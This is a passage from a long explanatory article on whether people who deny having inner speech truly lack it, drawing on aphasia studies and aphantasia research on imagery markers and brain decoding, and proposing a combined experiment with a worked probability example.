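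Her results suggest that she could find words and recognize rhymes, but could not find words silently. Langland-Hassan and colleagues consider this possibility and two others. Holding two silent words in mind to compare them may have been too hard for people with damaged language, although most of the patients had normal or mildly impaired attention and planning. The pictures may also have brought the wrong names to mind. Someone who thinks "package" has to discard it and find "box" before noticing a rhyme with "socks". All 11 patients did badly when asked to produce many words of one kind, such as animals. The silent test therefore measures more than inner speech, so a low score is weak evidence that a person has no inner speech.

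In a 2011 study by Geva and colleagues, 27 patients judged written words and got about 80 percent right. Some did well when reading silently but badly when reading aloud, as one would expect of people who can speak only in their heads. Others did well aloud but badly in silence, which makes them the closest match in aphasia research to Nora, the imaginary shopper who talks normally but produces no silent speech.

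In *Measuring Inner Speech Objectively and Subjectively in Aphasia*, Alexander, Langland-Hassan and Stark asked the same people to report inner words and to judge rhymes. They compared 20 people with mostly mild or moderate aphasia to 20 others.

| Test | People with aphasia | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Said they could silently name the picture | 97% | 99% |
| Named the picture aloud | 79% | 99% |
| Judged rhymes from pictures | 64% | 95% |
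| Judged rhymes from written words | 63% | 95% |
| Judged rhymes from spoken words | 76% | 96% |

The reports were not significantly related to scores on the picture rhymes (a correlation of 0.14). Nearly everyone with aphasia said "yes" to nearly every picture, so the reports varied too little to predict much. But this also means people with moderate aphasia claimed as many inner words as people with mild aphasia, although they did worse on the silent rhymes.

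Two patients said they could silently name every picture, but when they judged whether the pictures' names rhymed, they were right half the time, as they would be by guessing. They may not have had the words they claimed to have, or they may have had them but been unable to compare their sounds. They may also have silently said the wrong word and thought it sounded right. One of them often said a similar-sounding word when naming pictures aloud, such as "bowl" for "bow". If this patient did the same silently, the report of an inner word would be true, but the rhyme judgment would still be wrong.

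A third patient named 54 percent of the pictures aloud and claimed to have silently named all of them. But when asked how often, in general, they could say a word in their head but not aloud, the patient answered "rarely". At least one of these reports must be wrong. The patient did well on the picture rhymes (82 percent), which fits the claims about the individual pictures better than it fits the general answer.

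Some people without aphasia said they sometimes or often had a word in their heads that they could not say aloud. Alexander and colleagues find this unlikely and suspect that these people had tip-of-the-tongue moments in mind. If healthy adults can misunderstand the question, adults with damaged language probably can too.

Comparing the locations of brain damage has not settled whether reports and tests measure the same thing. *Using Lesion-Symptom Mapping with Support Vector Regression*, a thesis on 67 stroke survivors, found little overlap between the damage associated with fewer reported inner words and the damage associated with poor scores on a separate measure of word-finding, but none of the links between damage and scores were statistically significant.

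### Daily life and unawareness

*Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* reports on 23 adults, most with mild aphasia. For three weeks, they received a text message twice each weekday asking whether they were having inner speech when it arrived. They said "yes" about 78 percent of the time, and those with more severe aphasia did so about as often as the rest. Four participants said "yes" every time.

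This is far above the 26 percent that Hurlburt's team found with the beeper method, but the comparison is poor. The participants had a training session and weekly interviews rather than an interview after each day of sampling, and they knew to within an hour when the messages would come. The study also had no healthy group of the same age, so the figure does not show that strokes increase inner speech.

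The man who saw words as if on a teleprompter was one of the two people who reported the least inner speech. He had only traces of aphasia and was working in a demanding job. His score was low partly because he missed messages. The published percentages work out to 12 "yes" answers, 7 "no" answers and 14 unanswered messages, so he reported inner speech nearly two-thirds of the times he replied.

The researchers also classify him as probably having anosognosia, which means being unaware of one's own disability. If he does, his account of his thoughts might be unreliable too. But the researchers seem to have read his scores backwards. He and someone who knew him well each rated how much difficulty he had with tasks such as writing sentences, from 0 for none to 3 for a great deal. An unaware person should give the lower ratings, but his added up to 24.5 and the other person's to 8. The only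 other participant classified this way also gave the higher ratings. If the researchers did misread the scores, there is one less reason to doubt the man's description of seeing words. The study also had no clearly unaware participants, so it could not show how unawareness affects reports of inner speech.

Some people with aphasia really are unaware of their language problems, especially those with Wernicke's aphasia, which mainly affects comprehension. They may talk fluently without realizing that much of what they say makes no sense. So people can be badly wrong about their own language, but these patients fail to notice a loss, while the access explanation is about people who fail to notice inner speech they have. An unaware patient would be more likely to claim inner speech they lack than to deny inner speech they have.

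### People who lost their inner voice

Jill Bolte Taylor, a neuroanatomist, lost nearly all her inner speech for a time after a left-hemisphere stroke. In her book *My Stroke of Insight*, she describes "the dramatic silence that had taken residency inside my head" and says it affected her sense of who she was. She was better placed than Koski to judge that her inner speech was absent, because she knew what having it was like, but she was recalling a period when her brain was badly injured.

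Nautilus reports that Tinna Geula Phillips, who was fluent in six languages, lost her inner monologue and became almost mute when she had a stroke in 1997. When someone loses this much language at once, it is impossible to tell which of their difficulties come from losing the inner voice.

People can also lose only part of their inner speech. In *The illuminating quiet*, Tichborne, Liu and Bose (2024) studied the metaphors that people with aphasia use for inner speech in their autobiographies. Some of the writers described hearing words in their heads, and some described reasoning or conversing with themselves in words. Of these two abilities, only the first survived in one account and only the second in another.

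An often-cited 1982 paper by Levine and colleagues, *Language in the Absence of Inner Speech*, describes a man who could not speak after a stroke, and apparently could not speak silently either, but could still read with understanding and write. Langland-Hassan and colleagues count it among the few reports of intact language without inner speech.

### Would a lifelong absence be disabling?

In the Mount Royal University article, Morin relies on stroke patients to argue that a true absence of inner speech should cause severe problems. He has also published a paper on Bolte Taylor's case. People such as Koski seem to manage ordinary life, so by this argument they probably have inner speech but don't recognize it.

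But the patients' problems may come from losing language in general. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* describes patients who could repeat what they heard quite well but understood little of it, and who did very badly on reasoning tests. Across patients, scores on a test of working out and switching between rules depended more on comprehension than on the ability to repeat words, which is closer to silent rehearsal.

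Some patients also think well despite failing tests of inner speech. In *Metacognitive deficits in categorization tasks in a population with impaired inner speech*, people with aphasia who did badly on silent rhyming tests did as well as healthy people on three kinds of object-grouping task. In one of the three, they were worse than them at judging whether they had answered correctly. This gives some support to Morin's view that inner speech helps people monitor themselves, but the problem is much smaller than those he predicts.

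These results count against Morin only if the patients lacked inner speech. *Inner speech in post-stroke motor aphasia* reports that eight patients did poorly on tests of inner speech but said they used various kinds of it in their lives. If such self-reports are right, the patients kept some inner speech, and their ability to group objects does not show how well someone could think without inner speech.

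The evidence is better for a weaker version of Morin's claim, that inner speech helps people with difficult tasks. Fama, McCall and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence from aphasia suggests a bidirectional relationship*, studied 59 adults with aphasia and concluded that inner speech and executive function (the ability to plan and direct one's own thinking) affect each other. *Silent Strategies*, a dissertation on aphasia and healthy aging, reports that disrupting inner speech kept people from improving at complex reasoning. Someone without inner speech might therefore find some problems harder, or have to solve them another way, without being disabled.

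### From patients to healthy people

The stroke patients in these studies were over fifty on average, while a person who never had an inner voice would have learned to talk, plan and remember without one as a child, when the brain adapts much more easily. Similarly, someone who goes deaf at fifty faces difficulties that a person who grew up using sign language does not.

The patients who do well aloud but badly in silence suggest that a brain can produce speech aloud but not silently, which makes the absence explanation more plausible. They do not show that any uninjured brain works this way. The healthy low scorers in Nedergaard and Lupyan's study judged rhymes much better than most of these patients.

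A patient who says there is no word in their head usually cannot find the word. Koski finds words easily when he speaks, so if he has no silent words, the cause must be different. The patients also answer "yes" or "no" about a word they have just tried to find, while Koski is reporting that he has never noticed words coming to mind. The evidence that patients' reports are partly accurate therefore supports trusting a healthy person who tries to say "bear" silently and reports that nothing happened. It gives much less support to the claim that a person never has silent words.

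## Tests of people who report no mental images

Aphantasia, the lack of visual mental images, raises the same question about images that Koski's denial raises about words. A person who reports no images might form none, as Nora produces no silent speech. They might form images that never become conscious, like Tom's words, or experience images but overlook them, as Priya overlooks her words. Researchers have tested these possibilities much more thoroughly for images than for inner speech.

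In 1880 the English scientist Francis Galton asked people to think of that morning's breakfast table and describe the picture in their mind's eye. Most of the scientists he questioned said they had no such picture, though they could give lifelike descriptions of things they had seen. The lack of mental images is now called aphantasia. Phillips (2025), who considers himself aphantasic, says in *Aphantasia reimagined* that around 1 to 4 percent of people have it.

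Researchers usually identify aphantasia with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire. Respondents picture four scenes, such as one with a rising sun, and rate 16 features of them from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as normal vision). The total runs from 16 to 80, and researchers have set the cutoff for aphantasia anywhere from 23 to 32. A person could score 32 by having moderately clear images for half the items and none for the rest. Researchers therefore classify some people as aphantasic even though they report images, and the same problem arises with Nedergaard and Lupyan's low scorers.

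### Three signals that usually accompany images

When a person is shown red horizontal stripes in one eye and green vertical stripes in the other, they usually see one pattern at a time. People who have just imagined one of the patterns are more likely to see that one first. In *The blind mind* (2018), Keogh and Pearson used this effect to test whether people with aphantasia form no images or form them without realizing it.

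Fifteen people with aphantasia wore colored glasses that sent a different pattern to each eye. They tried to imagine one of the patterns for six seconds, then looked at the display and said which pattern they saw. According to Neuroscience News' *Blind in the Mind*, they did this nearly 100 times, and what they had tried to imagine made no difference to what they saw. In *Revisiting the blind mind* (2024), Keogh and Pearson found the same with more than fifty people.

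Imagining a pattern has only a modest effect on what people then see, even in people who have mental images. In *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia*, people with typical imagery saw the pattern they had imagined 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.6 percent for people with aphantasia, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The study also included mock trials, in which both eyes saw the same half-and-half picture, to detect people who simply named the color they had been told to imagine. Neither group favored that color in these trials.

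Another control used a plain, bright display, because bright light interferes with imagining. In *Unconscious mental imagery*, Nanay (2021) describes how showing this display during the six seconds weakened the effect in people with typical imagery but changed nothing in people with aphantasia.

The second signal is sweat, which makes the skin conduct electricity better when people are afraid. In 2021 Wicken, Keogh and Pearson measured skin conductance while people read frightening stories. The study had 22 participants with aphantasia and 24 without, according to IFLScience's *People with no mind's eye are harder to spook with scary stories*. The stories raised skin conductance in people without aphantasia but hardly at all in those with it. Frightening pictures affected both groups, so people with aphantasia were not generally less fearful. The researchers also had participants summarize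 the stories to make sure they had understood them.

The blogger Neurocritic (2020), in *Traces of Fear in Aphantasia*, criticized an early version of the study because the aphantasic group was older on average (33.7 years against 23.0). Neurocritic also wanted to know how frightened the participants had felt. Without ratings of their fear, it is unclear whether the stories scared people with aphantasia less or scared them without making them sweat.

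*Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, a newer study (2025) of how people unlearn fears, makes the skin test harder to interpret. People with aphantasia showed about as many skin responses as other people when researchers asked them to imagine something they feared. If they had no images, thinking about a danger can be enough to produce the response.

The third signal is pupil size. Pupils narrow in bright light, and also narrow slightly when people imagine something bright. Kay, Keogh and colleagues (2022), in *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia*, showed bright or dark triangles to 42 students and 18 people with aphantasia for five seconds. A black screen followed for eight seconds so any afterimage could fade. After two beeps, the participants were asked to imagine the triangles for five seconds while looking at a plain gray screen.

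The students' pupils were smaller when they imagined bright triangles than when they imagined dark ones. In people with aphantasia, pupil size did not differ reliably between the two (p = .67), although their pupils had reacted normally to the real triangles. They also seem to have been trying to imagine the triangles, since their pupils were wider when they had four to imagine instead of one, which is a sign of effort.

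The groups differed in age here too, by about 16 years, but the difference in pupil response remained after Kay and colleagues took age into account (p = .033). Students with a stronger pupil response to one imagined triangle also tended to show a stronger effect in the rivalry test (a correlation of 0.62). This suggests that the two tests measure the same thing.

### What a missing signal shows

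The rivalry and pupil results are evidence against the idea that people with aphantasia have ordinary images but fail to notice them. Such images should affect what people see and how wide their pupils are, even if people don't notice the images. The pupil results would also be hard to fake, since people cannot normally control their pupils.

Poor introspection or a generally strict criterion also does not easily explain why someone like Phillips reports no visual images, since he says his imagined sounds are reasonably vivid. This argument does not apply to people who report no imagery in any sense, who made up about 24 percent of people with aphantasia in a survey that Phillips cites. About 30 percent lacked only visual imagery.

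The tests give much less evidence about a single person. In Kay and colleagues' study, 11 of the 18 people with aphantasia lacked a pupil response in the expected direction to one imagined triangle, but so did 4 of the 42 students. If 2 percent of people have no mental images, then lacking the response would raise the chance that a randomly chosen person has none to only about 12 percent. For someone who already seemed as likely as not to have none, it would raise the chance to about 87 percent.

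The rivalry test has a similar problem. Kay and colleagues expected people with aphantasia to score below 65 percent, and all 18 did. But people with typical imagery averaged only 61.3 percent in the other study, so most of them would probably score below 65 percent too. Researchers therefore have to combine the test with the questionnaire.

### Imagined patterns in the visual cortex

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from brain scans. In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Pearson, asked people to imagine colored, striped disks on the left or right side of their view. Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia*, reports that 14 participants had aphantasia and 18 had typical imagery. Those with aphantasia rated the vividness of their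 attempts at about 1 on a scale from 1 to 4.

The researchers then trained a computer program to use activity in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, to identify which disk a person was trying to imagine. The program worked equally well in both groups, so this activity depended on which disk people were trying to imagine even when they reported no picture.

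But the activity in people with aphantasia was unusual. Each half of the brain normally handles the opposite side of a person's view. When people with typical imagery imagined a disk on the left, their right visual cortex responded more strongly, but in people with aphantasia the left visual cortex responded more strongly. The researchers also trained a program on brain activity from either seeing or imagining, then tested whether it could recognize the patterns from the other. It could for people with typical imagery but not for people with aphantasia.

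In *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), a press release from his university, UNSW, Pearson interprets the findings to mean that the brains of people with aphantasia do form images of a sort, but ones too weak or distorted to become conscious, which would make these people like Tom.

Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, replied that brain activity should not count as imagery unless it resembles the activity of seeing. Blomkvist, in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?*, explains why the resemblance matters. Nanay had proposed that unconscious images help people with aphantasia do well on visual memory tests, which would require the images to preserve what the person saw. If the images preserve it in the same form as seeing does, a program trained to recognize a disk from brain activity recorded while a person sees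 it should also recognize the disk from activity recorded while the person imagines it. If they preserve it in some other form, it is unclear why anyone should call them images.

People with aphantasia also had a smaller response in the visual cortex when they looked at real disks. This may have given the program less to learn from, which weakens the evidence from the failed test. Horikawa (2025), in *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics*, reports that visual features shared with perception could be decoded when people with aphantasia tried to imagine things, though somewhat less well than in other people. The two results are hard to reconcile, and Horikawa has so far presented his result only as a conference poster.

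The successful decoding may not reflect images either. Chang and colleagues did not track people's eyes, so small glances toward the imagined disk could have contributed. People with aphantasia also had more activity in brain regions associated with language and hearing, which could mean they were describing the disk to themselves in words.

For a 2026 conference presentation, *Aphantasia: Not the problem of neural representation?*, Hong and Yoon showed arrows to three people with aphantasia and asked them to imagine stripes tilted the same way. They could decode the tilt from early visual areas, as they could when the participants saw or remembered stripes. This adds to the evidence that trying to form an image produces a signal in these areas in people with aphantasia, but remembering the arrow's direction might have been enough to produce it.

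In *The Role of V1 Fovea in Visual Mental Imagery*, people with aphantasia tried to imagine patterns to the left or right of center. Activity decreased in the part of the visual cortex that handles the center of gaze, but it still carried information about the pattern. Both results suggest that something happens in the visual cortex when people with aphantasia try to imagine a pattern, but they do not show that an image forms.

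### Unconscious images, overlooked images or none

Michel, Morales and colleagues argue in *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight* that people with aphantasia have unconscious mental images. They compare aphantasia to blindsight, in which people guess accurately about things they say they cannot see. Their main evidence is that many people with aphantasia do well on tasks that seem to need images.

In one of these tasks, mental rotation, people see drawings of two three-dimensional shapes and decide whether one is a rotated version of the other. Most people take longer the further the shape has to turn, as if they were turning it in their minds. People with aphantasia show the same pattern and are about as accurate, though in some analyses they are slower.

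Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*, used brain activity to reconstruct pictures that people were remembering. This worked equally well for people who reported strong imagery and people who reported weak imagery, and the quality of the signal matched how precisely each person remembered.

Michel and colleagues still have to explain why the rivalry, skin and pupil signals are missing. They suggest that people with aphantasia may not have done what the researchers asked, because someone unaware of their own images might be unable to follow an instruction to form one. People with aphantasia may also not form images when a task, such as reading a story, does not require them.

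Phillips finds it implausible that people with aphantasia can form images but don't try to. People normally form images without trying when they read, and Wicken and colleagues had checked that their participants read the stories. In the pupil study, people with aphantasia worked harder when they had to imagine more triangles. If they need an incentive to form images, their pupils should begin to respond once researchers pay them to do it, and Phillips doubts this would happen.

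Cavalli, Plancher and colleagues avoided the problem of instructions by giving 151 people a task that did not mention images. It used a cue that should automatically bring an image to mind and so speed up the next response. The same people also did a version that explicitly asked for an image. People with typical imagery showed the effect in both versions, and people with aphantasia showed it in neither. This is good evidence against unconscious images in aphantasia, provided that the cue would trigger them.

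But Mckilliam and Kirberg (2025), in *Aphantasia and the unconscious imagery hypothesis*, note that a surprising number of people with aphantasia show significant effects of imagery on such tests. Some of them may therefore have unconscious images, even if the average person with aphantasia does not.

The comparison with blindsight has also met criticism. Bartolomeo and Arcangeli (2026), in *Congenital aphantasia is not imagery blindsight*, object that people with blindsight feel they are guessing and usually do only slightly better than chance, whereas people with aphantasia often do as well as anyone else and say they "just know" the answer, for example that spinach is darker than lettuce. They consciously know how things look without picturing them. In a review, Bartolomeo (2026) concludes that lifelong aphantasia comes from impaired access to visual representations rather than from their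 absence.

Researchers who think people with aphantasia have no images say that they do the tasks in other ways, and may put things into words. Most people remember vertical and horizontal lines more accurately than slanted ones. In one memory study, people with aphantasia did not, as if they were storing labels such as "two o'clock". A patient known as MX, who lost his visual imagery, did worse on a visual and spatial task while repeating "the" aloud but not while tapping a pattern. Other people show the reverse, so MX was probably using silent speech where they use images.

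Putting images into words cannot easily explain how well people with aphantasia do on every visual memory test. In a 2022 study by Knight and colleagues, people saw a tilted, striped disk for a quarter of a second before another pattern replaced it, which left little time to describe it. People with aphantasia remembered the tilt as well as others did.

Phillips proposes that people with aphantasia lack imagery of an object's color, brightness and detail but can still imagine where things are and how they would move. Brain damage can impair one of these abilities and largely spare the other. In 1985 Levine and colleagues described a patient who could imagine spatial layouts very well but not colors, faces or animals, and another with roughly the opposite problem.

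Mental rotation needs only shape and position, so a person with spatial imagery could do it normally. The rivalry test depends on color and pattern, and the pupil test on brightness, which would explain why those signals are missing. Takamura, Coustaty and colleagues (2026) report in *Similar eye movements in aphantasia and visualizers during mental map exploration* that people move their eyes in much the same way when they explore a map in their minds, whether or not they report images, which fits this account.

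If Phillips is right, people with aphantasia are correct that they have no mental pictures, and they don't report their spatial imagery because the questionnaire asks only about vividness.

Some evidence suggests that people overlook or underreport images. Of the people who chose the lowest answer for every item on the vividness questionnaire, 30 percent reported occasional brief flashes of imagery on another survey question. In a different study, people with aphantasia drew fewer objects from memory after looking at a photograph, but they were much less likely to draw objects that had not been there. Like Priya, they may have used a stricter criterion and left out things they half remembered.

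A strict criterion can explain missed flashes, but not the missing rivalry and pupil signals in people who were trying to form an image. The least plausible of these explanations is therefore that people with aphantasia generally have ordinary conscious images and overlook them. The evidence does not yet show whether they instead rely on unconscious images, spatial imagery or other strategies, and the answer probably differs from person to person. *The diversity of consciousness* (Monzel, Digard and Zeman, 2026) likewise treats imagery as varying in several ways.

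### What carries over to inner speech

Researchers could test people who deny having inner speech in the same way. They would need a signal that normally accompanies silent words and varies with the words, and would then check whether it is missing. They would also need a way to tell whether people were trying, as Kay and colleagues had with their four triangles.

The pupil study also supports asking about particular moments rather than about life in general. Students' pupils responded more on trials they rated as more vivid. But students with higher overall vividness scores, on the trials or on the questionnaire, did not have stronger responses than other students. Apparently they could compare their own images with each other, but not with other people's. If the same is true of inner speech, Koski might be able to tell whether he just said a word silently, but not whether he has less inner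 speech than his friends.

The decoding dispute suggests a limit on what brain scans could show about him. Even if a program could tell which word he was trying to say silently, he might not be producing silent speech, because his brain might be representing the word in some other way, such as by its meaning. It would help to know whether his brain activity resembled the activity when he says the word aloud.

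That comparison is possible because speaking involves movement. A person with aphantasia may never have formed a mental picture, but Koski talks every day, so his brain can clearly prepare words. People normally do this without noticing, which makes unconscious silent speech easier to believe in than unconscious images.

Silent speaking and imagined hearing can occur separately, so a test for only one of them could miss a person's inner speech.

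People with aphantasia usually say they cannot form images on purpose while awake, though many have visual dreams. Imagery tests also suit this claim because they test what people can do on request. Denials of inner speech are mostly about words that come without effort, so such tests suit them less well.

No involuntary marker of inner speech is as well established as the rivalry and pupil responses are for images. The closest is inner speaking-induced suppression. People who report little inner speech have the usual trouble with similar-sounding words, much as people with aphantasia perform normally on mental rotation. Researchers do not know whether people who report little inner speech would also lack the involuntary signals.

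## An experiment that could separate the explanations

Interviews, memory tests and brain recordings can each rule out some of the reasons a person might deny having inner speech, but researchers have rarely used more than one or two of them on the same people. The study proposed below, which nobody has run, combines existing methods.

A device that could read inner speech from the scalp would make most of the proposed study unnecessary. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) explains why researchers can't just train one. They would need recordings labeled with the words a person was silently saying at each instant, and they could only get those labels from a device that already read inner speech. If people imagine a word of their choice and name it afterwards, nobody knows exactly when they imagined it. If a cue tells them which word to imagine and when, the brain may be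 responding to the cue. The study therefore looks for effects that silent speech has on memory and on the brain's response to sound, without trying to read the words.

### Recruiting people and clarifying the question

Researchers would start with 40 people who deny having any inner speech and 40 who report a lot of it. If 1 percent of people deny it, finding 40 would mean screening about 4,000. Recruiting from online communities would be quicker. One for aphantasia, the lack of mental imagery, had more than 60,000 members when Nedergaard and Lupyan wrote their paper. But people who have read a lot about missing imagery may have settled on a description of themselves, so most participants should come from ordinary screening. The two groups should have the same native language and similar vocabulary, reading skill and education. Otherwise weak language skills could look like a lack of inner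 speech.

The second group would show what results each test gives in people who produce silent speech. Some of them may be wrong about their inner speech, as Lena was about her constant monologue, so they would go through the same interviews.

The researchers would then replace the question "Do you have an inner voice?" with examples, such as silently repeating a phone number, silently saying "aunt socks" as a reminder, or thinking of a friend's truck without words. They would ask separately about speaking, hearing and seeing words, and allow the answer "rarely". Karl, who took "voice" to mean a sound, would now say yes. Ines would say she repeats a phone number a few times a month. If half of the 40 were like Karl or Ines, the researchers would have to screen 8,000 people to find 40 who firmly deny having inner speech.

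Next, everyone would carry Hurlburt's beeper for ten days, with an interview about each day. Fernyhough told Scientific American that most people aren't very good at reflecting on their inner experience at first, so the researchers would discard the first day, leaving 54 samples per person. Someone who experienced inner speech at 26 percent of moments, the average in Hurlburt's work, would have less than a one in a million chance of reporting none. If a person reported none, and their reports were reliable, inner speech would probably occupy less than about 5 percent of their waking time. This stage should identify people who had generalized wrongly about themselves, but interviewing 80 people would take about 800 hours.

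The researchers would give the memory test before and after the interviews, because the interviews might also change how much people use words.

### Testing memory for sounds

In the memory test, participants would see five written words at a time and type them in order. Half of the lists would contain words that sound alike in the participants' own accent but are spelled differently. Participants would do the test in silence, while tapping a foot, and while repeating "la" aloud. A person who remembers written words by silently saying them should do worse on the similar-sounding lists in silence and while tapping, but not while repeating "la".

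The researchers would choose the repeated sound and its pace in advance. De Livio and colleagues think the effect of repetition probably depends on how the sound relates to the person's native language, and "la" is easy to say in most languages. A metronome would set the pace, and a microphone would show whether people kept to it. A camera would show whether anyone whispered or mouthed the words in the silent condition, since someone who could only whisper might otherwise appear to have silent speech.

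### Testing ability and habit

Researchers could use inner speaking-induced suppression to test whether people *can* speak silently. Participants would try to say "ba" or "bi" silently just as a recorded voice says one of those syllables. People who don't know how to do this could start by whispering.

The researchers would keep every attempt, including those that people rated as failures. Whitford and colleagues (2025) kept an average of 85 of 96 attempts when the voice said the syllable the student was silently saying, but only 73 of 96 when it said the other one. Technical faults should be about equally common in both cases, so the gap probably came mostly from the students' ratings. It may be harder to silently say "ba" while hearing "bi". Still, if people with ordinary inner speech often doubt their attempts, the doubts of someone who denies having inner speech are a poor reason to discard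 data.

The same participants would also do the 2026 version, in which Whitford and colleagues asked people only to remember a syllable. Comparing the two versions within each person would show what silent speaking adds. In ongoing work, Nedergaard and Lupyan have found that people with a lot of inner speech report having a harder time shutting it off, so the comparison may understate the effect of silent speaking in them.

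In a third version, participants would say the syllable aloud. *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech* notes that in people with schizophrenia, the brain's response to their own voice shrinks less than normal. So a person could speak silently and still lack the effect because their brain predicts the sound of speech poorly. Poor prediction would be a less likely explanation if the response shrank when they spoke aloud but not when they tried to speak silently.

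A simpler test of ability would be silent counting, checked against counting aloud as in the pupil study by Kuwamizu and colleagues. The same group has used counting to study inner speech in children aged three to six, so adults should easily understand the task. Since someone could keep pace by nodding, participants would also count while repeating "la". This should disrupt people who count in silent words more than people who picture the digits.

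Ines would probably pass all these tests, because she can speak silently but seldom does. To find out what people do *habitually*, researchers need tasks that encourage silent speech without mentioning it. Bo Yao, a psychologist at Lancaster University, describes one in the *Symposium on Inner Speech* (2026), which Gauker organized. Participants watch videos of everyday objects that start blurred and sharpen over ten seconds. They press a key when they recognize the object, then type what it is. They do this sometimes while tapping a foot and sometimes while repeating "aluminium".

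Yao expects silent words to prompt early guesses. Some would be right and some would need correcting, so recognition times would vary widely. Blocking silent speech should make recognition slower but less variable, mainly in people who usually think in words. Pilot results from 24 people were consistent with these predictions.

The task requires people who deny having inner speech to type the name of every object, which could make those who never talk to themselves start looking for the word. They could choose the object from a set of pictures instead. The test also depends on Yao's theory of how words affect recognition. If the theory is wrong, even people who constantly talk to themselves might not show the effect.

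A picture version of the memory test would use a better-established effect. Participants would see a cat, a hat, a bat, a mat and a rat one at a time, then tap the five pictures in the order they appeared. Other lists would show objects whose names sound different. Nobody would mention names. If the rhyming lists were harder than the others when participants stayed silent, but not when they repeated "la", they would probably have been naming the pictures silently.

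Scanning people's brains at rest would do little to separate the explanations. In the same symposium, Jutta Mueller and colleagues report that people who describe more inner speech have stronger links between the brain's language network and several regions outside it, even at rest. This suggests that the reports reflect a lasting difference between people. But people could have weaker links either because they produce less inner speech or because they notice less of it.

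### Retraining as a test

After the objective tests, the people who still denied having inner speech would go through a second round of sampling and interviews. They would practice saying words silently on purpose and noticing shortened or faint words. The researchers would then ask everyone again about their inner speech, to see whether their reports had moved closer to the test results.

An increase in reports of inner speech would mean little on its own, because people may say what they think an interviewer wants. Neither the interviewers nor the participants would know the results of the memory tests. Suppose the tests detected silent speech in 20 of the 40 people who denied it. If 12 of those 20 began to report words after retraining, and only 2 of the other 20 did, the training probably helped people notice speech they were already producing. If 11 of the other 20 also began to report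 words, suggestion would be the more likely cause.

Half of the participants could learn to notice mental pictures instead of words, over the same number of interviews. If this group also began to report more inner speech, repeated questioning would be enough to explain the change.

The researchers could also test whether people's reports became more accurate. After every memory list, they would ask whether the person had repeated the words silently. A person who answers accurately should have more trouble with similar-sounding words on the lists where they said yes than on the lists where they said no. If this difference appeared only after retraining, the person would have become better at judging their own silent speech. The small study by Cohen and Zhang gives some reason to hope for this, since brain activity rose with the loudness of people's inner speech.

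### What each explanation predicts

| Measure | Nora (no silent speech) | Tom (unconscious silent speech) | Priya (missed, forgotten or misclassified) | Karl (takes "voice" literally) | Ines (rarely, reported as never) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with examples | No: she has nothing to report | No: he experiences no words | Usually no: she has not noticed her words | Yes: he now understands the question | "Rarely": she can now say so |
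| Trained sampling | No words: there are none | No words: he experiences none | Words, unless she misses them even at the beep | Words: he knows he speaks silently | Few or none: the beeps rarely coincide with them |
| Written lists | No extra trouble with similar sounds: she doesn't store words by sound | Trouble that "la" removes: he rehearses without knowing | Trouble that "la" removes: she rehearses | Trouble that "la" removes: he rehearses | Probably trouble that "la" removes: the task encourages rehearsal |
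| Silent "ba" during EEG | No effect: she can't produce it | Effect only if he can start silent speech on request | Effect: she can produce it | Effect: he can produce it | Effect: she can produce it |
| Picture lists | No extra trouble with similar names: she doesn't name pictures silently | Trouble that "la" removes: he names them without knowing | Trouble that "la" removes: she names them | Trouble that "la" removes: he names them | Little or no trouble: she rarely uses words unprompted |
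| Reports after retraining | No change: she has nothing to notice | No change, unless attention makes his words conscious | Words, if training helps her notice them | No change: he already reports words | Still "rarely": this was true |

Several explanations predict the same results on some measures. Karl and Priya should do equally well on every objective test, so only the clarified question and the interviews can separate them. Nora and Ines may both report no words at 54 beeps and have no extra trouble with the pictures. If Ines can speak silently on demand, she should differ from Nora on the written lists and in the EEG test. Nora and Tom should give the same answers to questions and in interviews, so only the objective tests can separate them. If Tom can't start silent speech on request, he would resemble Nora in the EEG test too, so only the memory tests could separate them.

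Tom and Priya are the hardest to tell apart, because they could have the same result in every row if training doesn't help Priya notice her words.

The table leaves out the kind of person Pesci and colleagues propose, who prepares the sounds of words but not the mouth movements. This person should have trouble with similar-sounding lists even while repeating "la". Anyone who repeated it carelessly should have the same trouble, so the microphone recordings are essential.

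### A worked example

A test result should change how likely an explanation seems, by an amount that depends on how often the test is wrong. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Koski still denies having inner speech after the questions and interviews. Before any objective test, it seems equally likely that he produces no silent speech (absence) and that he produces it without noticing. He is then tested for a marker of silent speech, such as trouble with similar-sounding words. The marker appears in 80 percent of people who produce silent speech and 10 percent of people who don't.

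Suppose that among 200 people like Koski, 100 have unnoticed silent speech and 100 have none, and that the marker appears in 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. If Koski has the marker, the odds are 80 to 10, or 8 to 1, that he has unnoticed silent speech, a probability of about 89 percent. The marker is missing in 20 of the first group and 90 of the second, so if Koski lacks it, the odds are 90 to 20, or 4.5 to 1, that he has no silent speech, a probability of about 82 percent.

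The general rule is

odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of the result if speech is unnoticed ÷ chance of the result if speech is absent).

The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Someone who agrees with Morin that a real absence of inner speech is rare might start at 9 to 1 in favor of unnoticed speech. A missing marker would divide those odds by 4.5, leaving 2 to 1, so this person could still reasonably believe that Koski has inner speech.

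If a second marker had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, finding both markers would raise the odds in favor of unnoticed speech from 8:1 to 64:1. Finding only one would put the odds at 1.8:1. That would be likely for someone like Ines, whose written and picture lists should give different results.

The researchers could estimate the 80 percent from the people who report a lot of inner speech. The 10 percent is harder to estimate because it requires people who definitely produce no silent speech, and the study is partly meant to find out whether such people exist. The best substitute would be to test participants when hardly anyone could be speaking silently, such as while they repeat "la". The estimate would be wrong if Nora's brain handles the lists differently from the brain of a person whose silent speech is temporarily blocked.

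### How much testing would be enough

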